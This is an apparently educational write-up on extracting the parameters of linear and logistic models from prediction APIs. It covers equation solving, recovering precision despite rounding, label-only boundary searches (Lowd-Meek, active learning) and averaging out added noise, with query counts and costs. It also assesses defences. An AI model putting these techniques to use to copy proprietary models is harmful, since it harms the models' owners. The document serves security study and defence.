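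The method showed that Amazon used softmax for models with several classes and had no separate columns for missing values, while BigML used one-vs-rest models and added columns for missing values. The choice between softmax and one-vs-rest matters to an attacker who wants correct probabilities. If a service returns only labels, the two behave identically, because both choose the class with the highest score.

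The test set can be small. If a copy gives a wrong answer on 1% of inputs, 300 random tests have about a 95% chance of exposing the error and cost three cents on Amazon. The 10,000 random inputs that Tramèr and colleagues used in their local experiments would have cost $1, more than all four attacks together. Random tests can still miss an error that affects only a rare category, so the attacker should test every category at least once.

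Some conversions combine several fields. For instance, Amazon could create a column for every combination of education and job, and the score would no longer be a sum of separate contributions from each field. An attacker can detect such an interaction with four queries. In the loan model, the scores of the low-income owner and the high-income tenant add up to 2, as do those of the high-income owner and the low-income tenant. If the two sums differed, income and housing would interact, and the attacker would have to query each combination separately.

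Models that take text as input are harder to recover. Amazon could give a column to each word and each sequence of up to ten words. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack such models, but believed they would be easy to reverse-engineer, especially with some statistics about the training data. That seems right for single words, since testing a vocabulary of 50,000 would cost $5. But the same vocabulary has 2.5 billion possible two-word sequences, which would cost $250,000 to test one by one. Using longer texts to test many sequences at once would reduce the cost, but the attack would no longer be trivial.

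### Restricted and linked inputs

A form may accept only certain values or combinations of values. How much an attacker can recover depends on r, the maximum number of permitted inputs that are linearly independent after encoding, with the 1 for the intercept included. Exact outputs for r such inputs determine the output for every permitted input, but leave d + 1 - r degrees of freedom in the parameters. For the loan form, r is 3 and the model has five parameters, so two degrees of freedom remain.

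Whole-number fields don't hinder an attacker who receives exact scores. Querying ages 30 and 31 reveals the weight of age just as well as querying 30 and 30.5 would. Whole numbers also make line searches exact, since seven halvings are enough to find an edge among the 83 ages from 18 to 100.

Bounded ranges also don't hinder the attacker in exact arithmetic, because any short piece of a straight line determines the whole line. They matter more when the service rounds its answers, since rounding may hide the effect of a small change in a field. With binned fields, the attacker can't learn the weight of a bin outside the permitted range. Other customers can't reach that bin either, so the missing weight matters only if the attacker wants to use the copy on inputs outside that range.

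Linked fields can prevent full recovery. If a form requires total income to equal salary plus other income, the three weights w1 (salary), w2 (other income) and w3 (total) contribute

w1·salary + w2·other + w3·total = (w1 + w3)·salary + (w2 + w3)·other

The attacker can recover the two sums but not the three weights. A copy built from the sums works for every valid form, but it fails on records where the total includes something else, such as a partner's income. It also doesn't show how much the owner's model relies on each field.

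The biggest obstacle is a feature that the attacker can neither see nor control, such as a credit history that the lender looks up by the applicant's name. If the attacker always queries under the same name, the credit history adds the same constant to every score, and that constant becomes part of the recovered intercept. The copy has the right weights for the other fields but works only for that person.

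### What cloud services return now

Amazon Machine Learning, the service that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, is closed to new users. AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?* says the company no longer updates it and directs developers to SageMaker AI. The service may still be running for existing customers. Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026) reproduces AWS's lists of services that were in maintenance, due to close or already shut down as of July 3, 2026, and Amazon Machine Learning is on none of them.

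Its successors and competitors still return what an equation-solving attack needs:

| Service | Answer from a logistic model | Missing fields |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Machine Learning | Label and score | Accepted; their columns become 0 |
| SageMaker AI linear learner | Label and score | Expects a numeric vector of fixed length |
| BigQuery ML | Label and the probability of each class | Numbers become the mean; categories get an extra column |
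| BigML | Label and its probability | Numbers accepted only if the owner trained for missing values |

With SageMaker AI's default settings, the linear learner's score is a probability. Autopilot, AWS's automated model builder, returns only the label unless the owner asks for probabilities, according to AWS's *Configure inference output in generated containers*. BigML shows a warning when a customer tries to leave out a numeric field that the model requires.

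BigQuery ML's rules for missing values give an attacker extra information. Google Cloud's *The ML.PREDICT function* says that the service replaces a missing number with the column's mean in the training data. In the scaled example, a 45-year-old with no income entered gets a score of z = 0.5. The attacker already knows that z = 1 + 0.1·income - 0.1·age, so the service must have filled in an income of 40, which is the training mean. An empty category gets its own column and weight, but any category that did not occur in training gets a weight of 0. A made-up job title therefore works like an omitted field on Amazon and lets the attacker isolate the weight of each real title.

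Some users of BigQuery ML can read a model's weights directly, without an attack. Google Cloud's *The ML.WEIGHTS function* describes a command that lists the weights of a linear or logistic model, including one for each category, and converts them to the original units by default. Google intends it for people who work with the model in their own projects. An owner who sells predictions to outside customers can put a separate interface in front of the model that hides the weights and returns fewer digits, or only a label.

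## What rounding does to the recovered parameters

Every prediction service rounds its outputs. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues found that BigML reported five decimal places and Amazon 16 significant digits. An owner worried about extraction can return fewer digits. Rounding makes the three-query solution inexact, but an attacker can usually recover the lost precision by making more queries.

### From a rounded probability to an error in the score

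Rounding to two decimals changes a probability by at most 0.005. The effect on the score depends on the slope of the logit, which is 1/(p(1 - p)). A small error δp in the probability therefore causes a score error of about

δz ≈ δp/(p(1 - p))

At p = 0.5 the denominator is 0.25, its largest value, and the score is off by at most 0.02. Closer to 0 or 1 the denominator shrinks, and the same rounding does far more damage:

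| Answer | True probability | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.495 to 0.505 | -0.02 to 0.02 |
| 0.92 | 0.915 to 0.925 | 2.38 to 2.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.985 to 0.995 | 4.18 to 5.29 |
| 1.00 | 0.995 or more | 5.29 or more |

At the input (3, 0), the example model has a score of 6.5 and a probability of 0.9985, which rounds to 1.00. The logit of 1 is infinite, so the attacker gets no equation from this query and learns only that the score is at least 5.29. Each extra decimal extends the usable range of scores by about 2.3 in both directions. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because rounding shifts any score, however large, by at most half a rounding step.

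The three queries used earlier, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), now return 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. Their logits are 0.490, 2.442 and -0.490, which give b = 0.490 and w = (1.953, -0.979) instead of 0.5 and (2, -1).

All three recovered parameters are about 2% too small. Because they shrink by almost the same proportion, the decision boundary hardly moves, and the copy gives the right label on more than 99.9% of inputs drawn uniformly from -1 to 1. On inputs in that range, its probabilities are off by at most 0.6 percentage points, while the service's rounded answers are off by up to 0.5. A customer who was satisfied with whole percentages would lose very little by switching to the copy.

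### How the choice of queries changes the error in the weights

The attacker estimates each weight by dividing the difference between two scores by the change in the feature, so a small change enlarges the rounding errors. Replacing (1, 0) with (0.1, 0) gives an estimate of 2.19 for w1. With (0.01, 0), the model returns 0.62 and 0.63, and the estimate is 4.27, more than twice the true weight.

The condition number of the query matrix X measures this effect for all the parameters together. It is the largest factor by which solving the equations can magnify a relative error in the scores. It is 3.7 for the original three queries and about 300 with steps of 0.01 in both features. A high condition number means the inputs lie close together or almost on one hyperplane, so very different parameters produce nearly the same scores.

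Very large steps don't work either, because they push the probability towards 0 or 1. For a single weight, the best pair of queries has probabilities near 0.18 and 0.82, where two-decimal rounding changes the weight by at most about 2.2%. In the example, the queries (-1, 0) and (0.5, 0) have probabilities close to these and give w1 = 2.02. The attacker can't take a larger step in a 0/1 column, but can set the other fields so that both probabilities are near 0.5.

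In *Accuracy of approximations to recover incompletely reported logistic regression models*, Takada, Hoogland and colleagues (2022) give medical researchers the same advice. Many papers describe a risk model without publishing its equation, perhaps in some cases to protect intellectual property or charge royalties. The researchers built a web calculator from data on 5,667 births and tried to recover its equation. The calculator gives the probability of an operative delivery to the nearest 0.1%. Raising the mother's age from 25 to 60 increased this probability from 1.2% to 6.2%. Dividing the difference in logits by 35 years gave a weight of 0.048, which matched the original to three decimals. With a step of one year, the probability would have stayed at 1.2% or risen to 1.3%, giving an estimate of 0 or 0.081.

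All seven recovered weights and the recovered intercept were within about 1% of the originals. The method needs only eight queries, but Takada and colleagues knew that the model had no interactions or curved effects.

### Least squares over more queries

An attacker can also reduce the error by collecting more than d + 1 answers and fitting the parameters to the observed scores by least squares. Rounding pushes some scores up and others down, so the errors partly cancel.

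Suppose the attacker queries the example model at the nine points where each feature is -1, 0 or 1:

| Method | Queries | b | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving three equations | 3 | 0.490 | 1.953 | -0.979 |
| Least squares | 9 | 0.500 | 1.981 | -0.986 |
| Weighted least squares | 9 | 0.502 | 1.993 | -0.995 |

The weighted version multiplies each equation by p(1 - p) before solving, which gives less weight to the uncertain scores near 0 and 1. The weighting cuts the error in w1 from 0.047 to 0.007.

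Sending the same input twice doesn't reduce the rounding error, because the service returns the same rounded output each time. (A later section covers random noise, which repeated queries can average out.) With varied inputs, rounding errors behave roughly like random ones, so halving the error in the recovered parameters takes about four times as many queries.

The attacker can't use an answer of 1.00 or 0.00 in the least-squares calculation because its logit isn't finite, but the answer still gives one bound on w·x + b. Any other rounded answer gives two bounds. For example, an answer of 0.62 means that w·x + b lies between 0.468 and 0.511. A linear programming solver can find the range of parameters that satisfies all these bounds.

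### Finding where the rounded answer switches

A line search improves precision much faster. The attacker varies x1 between 0 and 1 to find where the rounded probability switches from 0.62 to 0.63. If the service rounds to the nearest hundredth, the true probability at that point is 0.625, so the score is ln(0.625/0.375), or about 0.5108. Locating the switch precisely gives the attacker an equation almost free of rounding error.

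Three such points are enough for the example model:

| Switch | True score | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 to 0.63 | 0.5108 | (0.0054, 0) |
| 0.91 to 0.92 | 2.3763 | (0.9381, 0) |
| 0.39 to 0.38 | -0.4684 | (0, 0.9684) |

The first two rows give w1 = 2 and b = 0.5, and the third then gives w2 = -1. Twenty halvings of a range of length 1 locate a switch to within a millionth, so about 60 queries determine the parameters to within a few millionths. Each additional halving per switch halves the error. The attacker can also save about five halvings per switch by first solving for rough parameters and searching only near the predicted position.

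For the search, the attacker needs only one field that can be varied in small steps. With raw inputs, the model from the previous section is z = 1 + 0.1·income - 0.1·age, with income in thousands of dollars. For a 45-year-old, the rounded output switches from 0.62 to 0.63 at an income of $40,108, and for a 46-year-old at $41,108. The attacker learns that one year of age offsets $1,000 of income, even though the form accepts only whole years. If every field is a category or a coarse whole number, the attacker can't locate the switch precisely and learns only bounds on the weights.

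The attacker must also know how the service rounds. A service that cuts off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest hundredth switches from 0.62 to 0.63 at a true probability of 0.63. The attacker can distinguish the two rules with one query, (3, 0), which returns 1.00 if the service rounds to the nearest hundredth and 0.99 if it cuts off digits.

### Why coarse rounding still reveals the scale

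An attacker who sees only labels can find just one boundary, which doesn't determine the scale of the parameters. Rounding to two decimals creates 100 parallel boundaries, one between each pair of neighbouring outputs, and the attacker knows the score on each.

An attacker can recover the scale of the parameters from two boundaries. Suppose the service rounds each probability to the nearest of 0, 0.5 and 1. The output switches at true probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, where the scores are -1.099 and 1.099. Along the x1 axis of the example model, the switches occur at x1 = -0.799 and x1 = 0.299. The score rises by 2.197 over a distance of 1.099, so w1 = 2. If all the parameters were ten times larger, the switches would be only 0.11 apart. Rounding to 0 or 1 leaves only one boundary, so the attacker has label-only access, which the next section covers.

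Whether the attacker knows the thresholds matters more than the number of possible answers. If a lender reports risk grades A, B and C but keeps the thresholds secret, the attacker can find two parallel boundaries but doesn't know the score on either. Multiplying the parameters and thresholds by 10 would leave every grade unchanged, so the attacker can't determine the scale of the parameters.

Takada and colleagues had a similar problem with a simplified points table, which gave each risk factor a whole number of points and listed only the average predicted risk in three bands: 8%, 30% and 46%. They matched each average to the middle of its band to estimate the scale. The resulting weights were 22% to 40% too small, and the estimated risk for a high-risk patient was 38% instead of 48%. They used only the published table, so the result shows how much accuracy a reader can lose because of wide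 bands, but not how much an attacker with unlimited queries would lose.

### Measured effects of rounding

Tramèr and colleagues rounded their softmax models' class probabilities to between two and five decimals and repeated the equation-solving attack. Rounding to four or five decimals did not affect the attack's success. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the copies were still far better than those made from labels alone.

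The error formula explains most of this result. With four decimals, the score of a binary model is off by at most 0.0002 near the decision boundary, so very few labels can change. Softmax models are more sensitive to coarse rounding because some classes have small probabilities. The log-ratio of two classes has an error of about δp/pi + δp/p0, so at two decimals a class with a probability of 0.02 can add as much as 0.25 to the error. A class whose probability rounds to 0.00 has no finite log-ratio, although a numerical search can still use the answer.

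The experiment probably overstates how much rounding to two or three decimals protects the model. Tramèr and colleagues reran an attack designed for precise answers and did not search for the points where the rounded values change. They also reported label errors on test data, which are a weak measure of how accurately the attack recovered the weights.

Some services round their outputs and return only the probability of the most likely class. With c > 2 classes, each answer then contains one number instead of c - 1. For the five-class race model, an attacker would need about 424 answers, one for each unknown difference, instead of 106.

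Newer tests of rounding mostly target neural networks, and they show how much the result depends on whether the attacker adapts. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* (Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja) studied small networks whose outputs are linear within separate regions of the input space. An existing attack, which compares outputs at extremely close inputs, succeeded in eight of nine runs without meaningful rounding and in none when outputs were rounded to steps of about 5 × 10^-10.

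The researchers then rewrote the attack to use inputs much farther apart. The error in an estimated slope is at most the rounding step divided by the distance between the two inputs, so fine rounding causes little error when the inputs are far apart. The new attack produced a useful copy in all six runs with rounding steps of about 2 × 10^-6 or smaller, where "useful" meant only that the average output error was below 50%. It succeeded in only one of six runs with steps of 3 × 10^-5, which is finer than four-decimal rounding. A network's slope changes from one region to the next, which limits how far apart the inputs can be. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the attacker can use the whole permitted range, and rounding to four decimals doesn't protect the model.

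*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites this attack, along with others that use only labels, as evidence that limiting output precision does not generally prevent parameter extraction.

For models that predict a number, *BODAME* (2021) tested much coarser rounding on a wine data set. The defender rounded each prediction to a whole number, and the attacker trained a copy on the rounded values. The rounding added almost no protection.

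Rounding can still increase the number of queries needed to recover exact parameters. *HE-OFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning under encryption, reports that recovering one linear layer takes 769 exact scores, or between 12,000 and 200,000 labels. With rounded answers, a line search of 20 halvings for each of 769 switches would take about 15,400 queries, close to the lower end of the label-only range. Those queries would cost $1.54 at Amazon's 2016 price. An attacker who needs only approximate weights can skip the line searches and use far fewer queries.

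Rounding also makes the service less useful, especially in lending, where most default probabilities are low. At two decimals, a lender would see 0.01 for a borrower with a 0.6% risk and for one with a 1.4% risk, although the expected loss on the second loan is more than twice as high. Rounding to two significant digits would solve this by returning 0.0060 and 0.014. But it would help the attacker, because an answer of 0.01 leaves the score anywhere in a range 1.1 wide, while an answer of 0.014 narrows that range to 0.07.

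## Recovering the decision boundary from yes-or-no answers

If a service returns only "yes" or "no", each query tells the attacker which side of the decision boundary one input lies on. This is at most one bit, whereas an exact score gives an equation in the parameters. The attacker can still locate the boundary to any precision by searching for inputs where the answer changes. Multiplying all d + 1 parameters by the same positive number changes none of the answers, so the attacker can't recover their scale and has only d numbers to find.

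### The Lowd-Meek algorithm

Lowd and Meek published the standard method in 2005. The attacker starts with one input that gets a "yes" and one that gets a "no". The method has four steps:

1. Find a feature that flips the label. Starting from the "yes" input, change the features one at a time to their values in the "no" input. The label has to change within d queries, and the feature that changes it has a non-zero weight. Set this weight to 1 if the "yes" side has the larger value, and to -1 otherwise.
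2. Halve the interval. The inputs just before and after the flip differ in only this feature. Query the midpoint, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat until the "no" end is almost on the boundary.
3. Move the same feature one unit further into the "no" region. On the attacker's scale, the score is now -1.
4. Search along each of the other features. Change one feature by larger and larger amounts in both directions until the label flips, then halve the interval again. If the flip comes after a change of t, the feature's weight is 1/t, because the change has raised the score by exactly 1.

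Suppose the attacker of the example model knows that (0, 0) gets a "yes" and (-1, 1) gets a "no":

| Step | Input | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (-1, 0) | no | x1 flips the label; set w1 = 1 |
| 2 | (-0.5, 0) | no | Boundary between -0.5 and 0 |
| 2 | (-0.25, 0) | yes | Boundary between -0.5 and -0.25 |
| 2 | (-0.375, 0) | no | Boundary between -0.375 and -0.25 |
| 2 | Further halvings | | Boundary at (-0.25, 0) |
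| 3 | (-1.25, 0) | no | Score is -1 on the attacker's scale |
| 4 | (-1.25, -4) | yes | Flip between x2 = 0 and x2 = -4 |
| 4 | Further halvings | | Flip at x2 = -2, so w2 = -0.5 |

The score is zero at (-0.25, 0), so b = 0.25. The attacker now has w = (1, -0.5) and b = 0.25, which are the true parameters divided by 2. Without step 3, the search along x2 would start on the boundary, where a tiny change flips the label, so the attacker would learn only the sign of w2.

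A single probability from another source would determine the scale, as long as the service's threshold is 0.5. If the applicant at (1, 0) learns from a letter that the model's probability was 92.4%, the true score is 2.5. The copy's score there is 1.25, so the attacker doubles all the copy's parameters.

Changing a feature with zero weight never flips the label, so the attacker has to decide when to stop searching. Lowd and Meek assume a smallest ratio δ between any two non-zero weights. If a change of 1/δ in either direction doesn't flip the label, the attacker sets the weight to zero. Under this assumption, they prove that the attacker can find every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε using polynomially many queries.

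Step 1 can fail if the attacker controls too few features. In Lowd and Meek's spam experiments, the attacker could change only the words in the body of a message. In 27.6% of the runs against the logistic regression filter, no such change flipped the label, because other features decided the class. Lowd and Meek expected that starting from a different pair of messages would usually solve this.

### Searching along a single field

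Steps 3 and 4 can take the attacker outside the permitted range. If both features must lie between -1 and 1, the service will reject (-1.25, 0). The attacker can take a smaller step instead, such as from (-0.25, 0) to (-0.5, 0). The label then flips at x2 = -0.5, and dividing the step of 0.25 by the change of 0.5 gives the same ratio as before.

The attacker can also search along the same field every time. Krivcenko, Nguyen and de Wolf (2026), in *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions*, use the fact that the boundary's position along a fixed direction is a linear function of the starting point, with slopes proportional to the weights. In the example, the boundary lies at x1 = -0.25 + 0.5x2, so a search along x1 finds it at -0.25 when x2 = 0 and at 0.25 when x2 = 1. The difference, 0.5, is -w2/w1. Each search gives the attacker a number instead of a label, and d such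 numbers determine the boundary through linear equations, much as exact scores do.

This method needs only one field that accepts small changes. As with rounded probabilities, a search along income reveals the relative weight of age even if the form accepts only whole years. Ticking a box also shifts the income at which the answer changes, and the size of the shift gives the box's relative weight. The shifted boundary must still fall within the incomes that the form accepts.

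### How many queries the boundary takes

A line search over a range R to a precision of ε takes about log2(R/ε) queries. For a range of 2 and a precision of one millionth, that is 21 queries. The example model needs two searches, so recovering it takes about 42 queries, plus a few to find the first flip. It takes three queries when the model returns exact probabilities.

No method can do much better, because q yes-or-no answers can produce at most 2^q different records, and so at most 2^q different copies. Krivcenko and colleagues explain that the number of weight vectors at least ε apart grows like 1/ε raised to a power proportional to d. Telling them apart therefore takes a number of queries of order d·log(1/ε), and known methods achieve this. (Krivcenko and colleagues also show that a quantum computer could manage with order log(d/ε), but only if the service evaluated the model on quantum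 superpositions of inputs, which an ordinary web interface can't do.)

The Lowd-Meek algorithm comes close to the bound unless some weights are very small. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give its number of queries as order d·log(1/(aε)), where a is the smallest weight divided by the length of the weight vector. They also point out that any algorithm that learns a classifier by choosing its own inputs is an extraction attack. Attackers can therefore borrow from active learning, the branch of machine learning where the goal is to learn from as few labels as possible.

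*Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) presents one such algorithm, called dimension coupling. It requires a boundary through the origin, which an attacker can arrange by finding one boundary point and measuring all inputs from there. The algorithm varies two features, keeps the others at zero, and finds the direction of the weights in that plane by repeatedly halving the range of possible angles. It then treats this direction as a single new feature and pairs it with the next one. After d - 1 rounds, it has the direction of the full weight vector.

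Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a different algorithm, which tracks the weight vectors that fit all the answers so far and chooses each query to rule out about half of them. On a linear classifier with 64 features, trained on images of handwritten digits, it took 900 queries to bring the error down to 10^-4. The error is the distance between the true and recovered weight vectors after scaling both to length 1. At Amazon's price, 900 queries cost $0.09. A weight vector scaled to length 1 has 63 free coordinates, and fixing each to 10^-4 takes about 13.3 bits, so the counting argument gives a minimum of roughly 840 queries, and the attack came within about 10% of that.

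They also ran the Lowd-Meek algorithm, with much worse results:

| Data set | Lowd-Meek queries | Lowd-Meek error | Dimension coupling queries for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 189 | 0.071 | about 113 |
| Breast Cancer | 940 | 0.162 | about 295 |
| Digits | 1,879 | 0.665 | about 717 |

The last column follows from the ratios that Chandrasekaran and colleagues report. An error of 0.665 corresponds to an angle of 39 degrees between the two weight vectors. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions around a boundary point, the copy would mislabel more than a fifth of them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the Lowd-Meek algorithm is not designed to minimise this kind of error. The algorithm also measures every weight against the first feature that flips the label. If that feature has a small weight, the important features flip the label after tiny changes. A search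 with fixed precision measures such changes poorly, which may explain part of the gap.

All these counts assume that the attacker can choose the inputs. According to Krivcenko and colleagues, an attacker limited to random inputs needs on the order of d/ε queries. Halving the error then doubles the number of queries, whereas with chosen inputs it adds only about one query per feature.

### Retraining a copy

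Instead of searching for the boundary directly, the attacker can train a new model on the labels that the service returns. Tramèr and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the inputs for this:

- Uniform retraining uses random inputs.
- Line-search retraining uses inputs near the target's boundary, which the attacker finds by halving.
- Adaptive retraining works in rounds. The attacker trains a first copy on random inputs, queries new inputs near the copy's own boundary, adds the answers to the training data and trains again.

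Inputs near the copy's boundary are useful to query because the copy's predictions are least certain there. An input deep inside the "yes" region would get a "yes" from almost any plausible model, so the attacker would learn very little from querying it.

The targets were the six two-class models from their equation-solving tests.

| Method | Average queries | Queries per parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
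| Equation solving, with probabilities | 41 | 1 | Same label on every tested input |
| Adaptive retraining, labels only | 827 | about 20 | Over 99% agreement |
| Lowd-Meek, labels only | about 2,050 | about 50 | Most accurate label-only attack at large budgets |

Extracting the largest model with the Lowd-Meek algorithm took 5,650 queries. Withholding probabilities increased the number of queries needed about 50-fold, but at Amazon's price even the largest attack would have cost $0.57. When few queries were allowed, adaptive retraining gave better copies than Lowd-Meek, probably because Lowd-Meek finds one weight at a time and produces no useful copy until it has searched along most of the features.

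Adaptive retraining also works better on services that encode categorical features themselves. The Lowd-Meek algorithm cannot search along a column that takes only the values 0 and 1. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the adaptive attack with raw records, leaving the one-hot encoding to the service, and saw no major difference in accuracy.

### More than two answers

The Lowd-Meek algorithm assumes a single flat boundary, but a model with several classes has a separate boundary between each pair of neighbouring classes. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used only retraining against softmax models. With 100 queries per parameter, the copies agreed with their targets more than 99.9% of the time. The attack took 26,000 queries on average. The ten-class Digits model took 65,000, which would cost $6.50 at Amazon's price. Equation solving achieved similar or better results with a hundredth of the queries.

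Adaptive retraining again worked best, but line-search retraining did no better than random inputs, possibly because the attacker has to divide the searches among many boundaries. In principle, an attacker could measure these boundaries one at a time. Close to a point where two classes meet, the model behaves like a two-class linear classifier, so small line searches around that point reveal the difference between the two classes' weights, up to scale.

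Some services can give a third answer, such as "review needed", instead of a label. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares two rules for when to do this. If the service withholds labels for inputs close to the boundary, each withheld label confirms that the boundary is nearby, and the attacker can find it with order d·log(1/ε) queries. If the service withholds labels at random, the attacker loses some queries but can search with the rest. For linear classifiers and common input distributions such as the normal, the attacker needs the same number of queries under both rules, up to a constant factor. Withholding 30% of labels at random multiplies the number of queries by about 1/0.7, or 1.4.

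### When every feature is yes or no

Line searches are impossible if every feature is binary. Lowd and Meek prove that, with such features, even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Suppose three boxes have weights 3, 5 and 9, a fourth has weight 0.5, and the model outputs "yes" if the sum of the ticked boxes' weights exceeds 12. Since 3 + 9 = 12, an applicant who ticks the first and third boxes gets a "no", and ticking the fourth as well changes the answer to "yes". If the threshold is 10, the fourth box never matters, because no combination of 3, 5 and 9 adds up to 10. With a long list of large numbers, finding out whether such a combination exists can be extremely hard, even for someone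 who knows all the weights.

Copying a classifier exactly can also take a very large number of queries. *Learning Read-Once Functions Using Subcube Identity Queries* (2010) proves that identifying a linear classifier on n yes/no features can require at least as many queries as there are ways to choose half of the features, even if no weight is negative. For 20 features, that is 184,756 queries.

For example, suppose a model returns "yes" for any form with more than ten of its 20 boxes ticked. Slightly raising the weights of ten particular boxes can produce a model that also returns "yes" when exactly those ten are ticked, and gives the same label as before on every other form. The attacker can detect the change only by submitting that form, and any group of ten boxes could be the one whose weights were raised.

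Neither result gives the owner much protection. In the 20-box example, a copy that misses the change is wrong on one of 1,048,576 possible forms. An attacker who wants high agreement can ignore such differences and any feature that never changes the label. If the form has even one field that accepts small changes, such as income, the attacker can usually measure the weights of the tick boxes by searching along that field.

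### Finding a first example of a rare class

The Lowd-Meek algorithm requires one input from each class, but a fraud filter may flag only one transaction in a thousand. If the rarer class makes up a share p of random inputs, the attacker needs about 1/p random queries to see it for the first time. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, study this cost for normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm learns the boundary with a number of queries of order

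min(1/p, 1/ε) + d·polylog(1/ε)

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Here ε is the share of inputs that the copy may mislabel in addition to a small multiple of the errors that even the best linear model would make, and polylog means a power of the logarithm. The search for the rare class never has to cost more than order 1/ε, because if p is smaller than ε, a copy that always gives the common answer is already good enough.

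Trying extreme inputs can avoid the need for about 1/p random queries. Suppose the example model had an intercept of -6 instead of 0.5, and both features followed a standard normal distribution. The model would return "yes" for only about one random input in 270. But the input (10, 0) has a score of 14, so an attacker who tries large positive and negative values of each feature gets a "yes" almost immediately. This works because the intercept hardly matters far from the origin, and about half of all directions lead to each class.

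Diakonikolas and colleagues warn that this shortcut is fragile. Extreme inputs are so unlikely under the normal distribution that a service could answer them arbitrarily without noticeably affecting its overall accuracy. The attacker would then learn nothing from them and could hardly avoid making on the order of 1/p queries. In practice, a service that rejects implausible values would also block the shortcut.

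The attacker can also avoid the search if they already know a few members of the rare class. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a small number of random examples removes the 1/p term. A fraudster may have a record of blocked transactions, for instance, and a broker knows which clients a lender has turned down. Even without such examples, the 1,000 queries needed to find a class with a 0.1% share would cost ten cents at Amazon's price. The search is a serious obstacle only where queries are expensive or limited, for example if each one requires a loan application.

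Rare classes are a bigger problem for an attacker who can query only existing records. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with d features and a rare class that makes up a share p of the records, this attacker needs on the order of d/p queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, unless the collection of records is exponentially large. The attacker needs about d rare examples to estimate the direction of the weights, and finding one hardly helps to find the next, because random records with many features have little in common. With 100 features and a share of 1%, the attack takes on the order of 10,000 queries. An attacker who can edit records needs only about 100 queries to find the first rare example, and can then run line searches from it.

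### Labels that follow from past answers

Someone who holds a fixed set of past answers and cannot send any more queries may still be able to predict new labels with certainty. Otto and colleagues work out exactly which ones. Each past answer restricts the unknown parameters: w·x + b is at least 0 for every "yes" input and at most 0 for every "no" input. For a new input, a linear programming solver finds the highest and lowest scores that any parameters satisfying these restrictions could give. If the highest score is not above 0, the label must be "no", and if the lowest is above 0, it must be "yes". (Otto and colleagues ignore the question of which label the boundary itself gets.)

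Any point between two "no" inputs must also be a "no". Otto and colleagues show that the region known to be "no" extends further, because "yes" answers can also be used to locate "no" inputs. Suppose the example model answers "yes" at (0, 0) and "no" at (-1, 0). Then (-2, 0) must also be a "no". If it were a "yes", then (-1, 0) would also be a "yes", because it lies halfway between (-2, 0) and (0, 0).

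In general, an input x is certain to get a "no" if it can be written as

x = (weighted sum of "no" inputs) - (weighted sum of "yes" inputs)

where no weight is negative and the weights in the first sum add up to exactly 1 more than those in the second. In the example, (-2, 0) = 2·(-1, 0) - 1·(0, 0), and 2 - 1 = 1. If the model has also answered "no" at (0, 1), then (-1, 1) must be a "no" too, because it equals (-1, 0) + (0, 1) - (0, 0). For a certain "yes", the two groups swap places.

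The attacker can use this test to skip queries whose answers are already certain. The model's owner can apply it to a customer's query log. The share of typical inputs whose labels follow from the log measures how much of the model's behaviour that customer can already reproduce with certainty.

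## Adding noise to the answers and averaging it out

Instead of rounding its outputs, a service can add random noise to them, so that the same input no longer always gives the same answer. The attacker then collects more answers and averages them. This usually works against linear models, because noise small enough for customers to tolerate in a single answer mostly cancels out over a few thousand answers.

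### Averaging numeric answers

Suppose the example model adds noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score it returns. With the usual three queries, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the attacker's estimate of the intercept is typically off by 0.1 and each weight by about 0.14, because a weight is the difference between two noisy answers. Sending each input r times and averaging the answers divides the noise by the square root of r, so cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 repeats. The attacker then needs 300 queries for the example model and 10,100 for a model with 100 features, which would cost $1.01 at Amazon's 2016 price.

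If the service adds the noise to the probability, the attacker should average the answers before applying the logit, because a single noisy answer may be above 1 and have no logit. Even then, the average can be biased when the true probability is high. At (1, 0), the true probability is 0.924. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the service replaces anything above 1 with 1, the average settles at 0.911, which gives a score of 2.33 instead of 2.5 however often the attacker repeats the query. The attacker can avoid this bias by using inputs with probabilities near 0.5.

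Blocking repeated queries, or storing the first noisy answer and returning it every time, doesn't help the owner much, because least squares works just as well on inputs that are all different. If the attacker of the 100-feature model sends 10,100 random inputs with every feature between -1 and 1, each weight is off by about 0.0017, compared with 0.014 for 100 repeats of the all-zero and single-1 inputs. The random inputs do better because every answer depends on all the weights. About 250 of them would match the accuracy of the 10,100 repeated queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also note that learning methods for regression tolerate noise without repeated queries.

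### The query-flooding attack

*Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who sends d + 1 linearly independent inputs r times each, averages the answers for each input and solves the resulting equations for the parameters. Several of the same researchers automated the choice of r in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020). The attacker starts with two copies of each query, tests whether the noise looks Gaussian or Laplace, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true answer. If the interval is too wide, the attacker doubles r and tries again.

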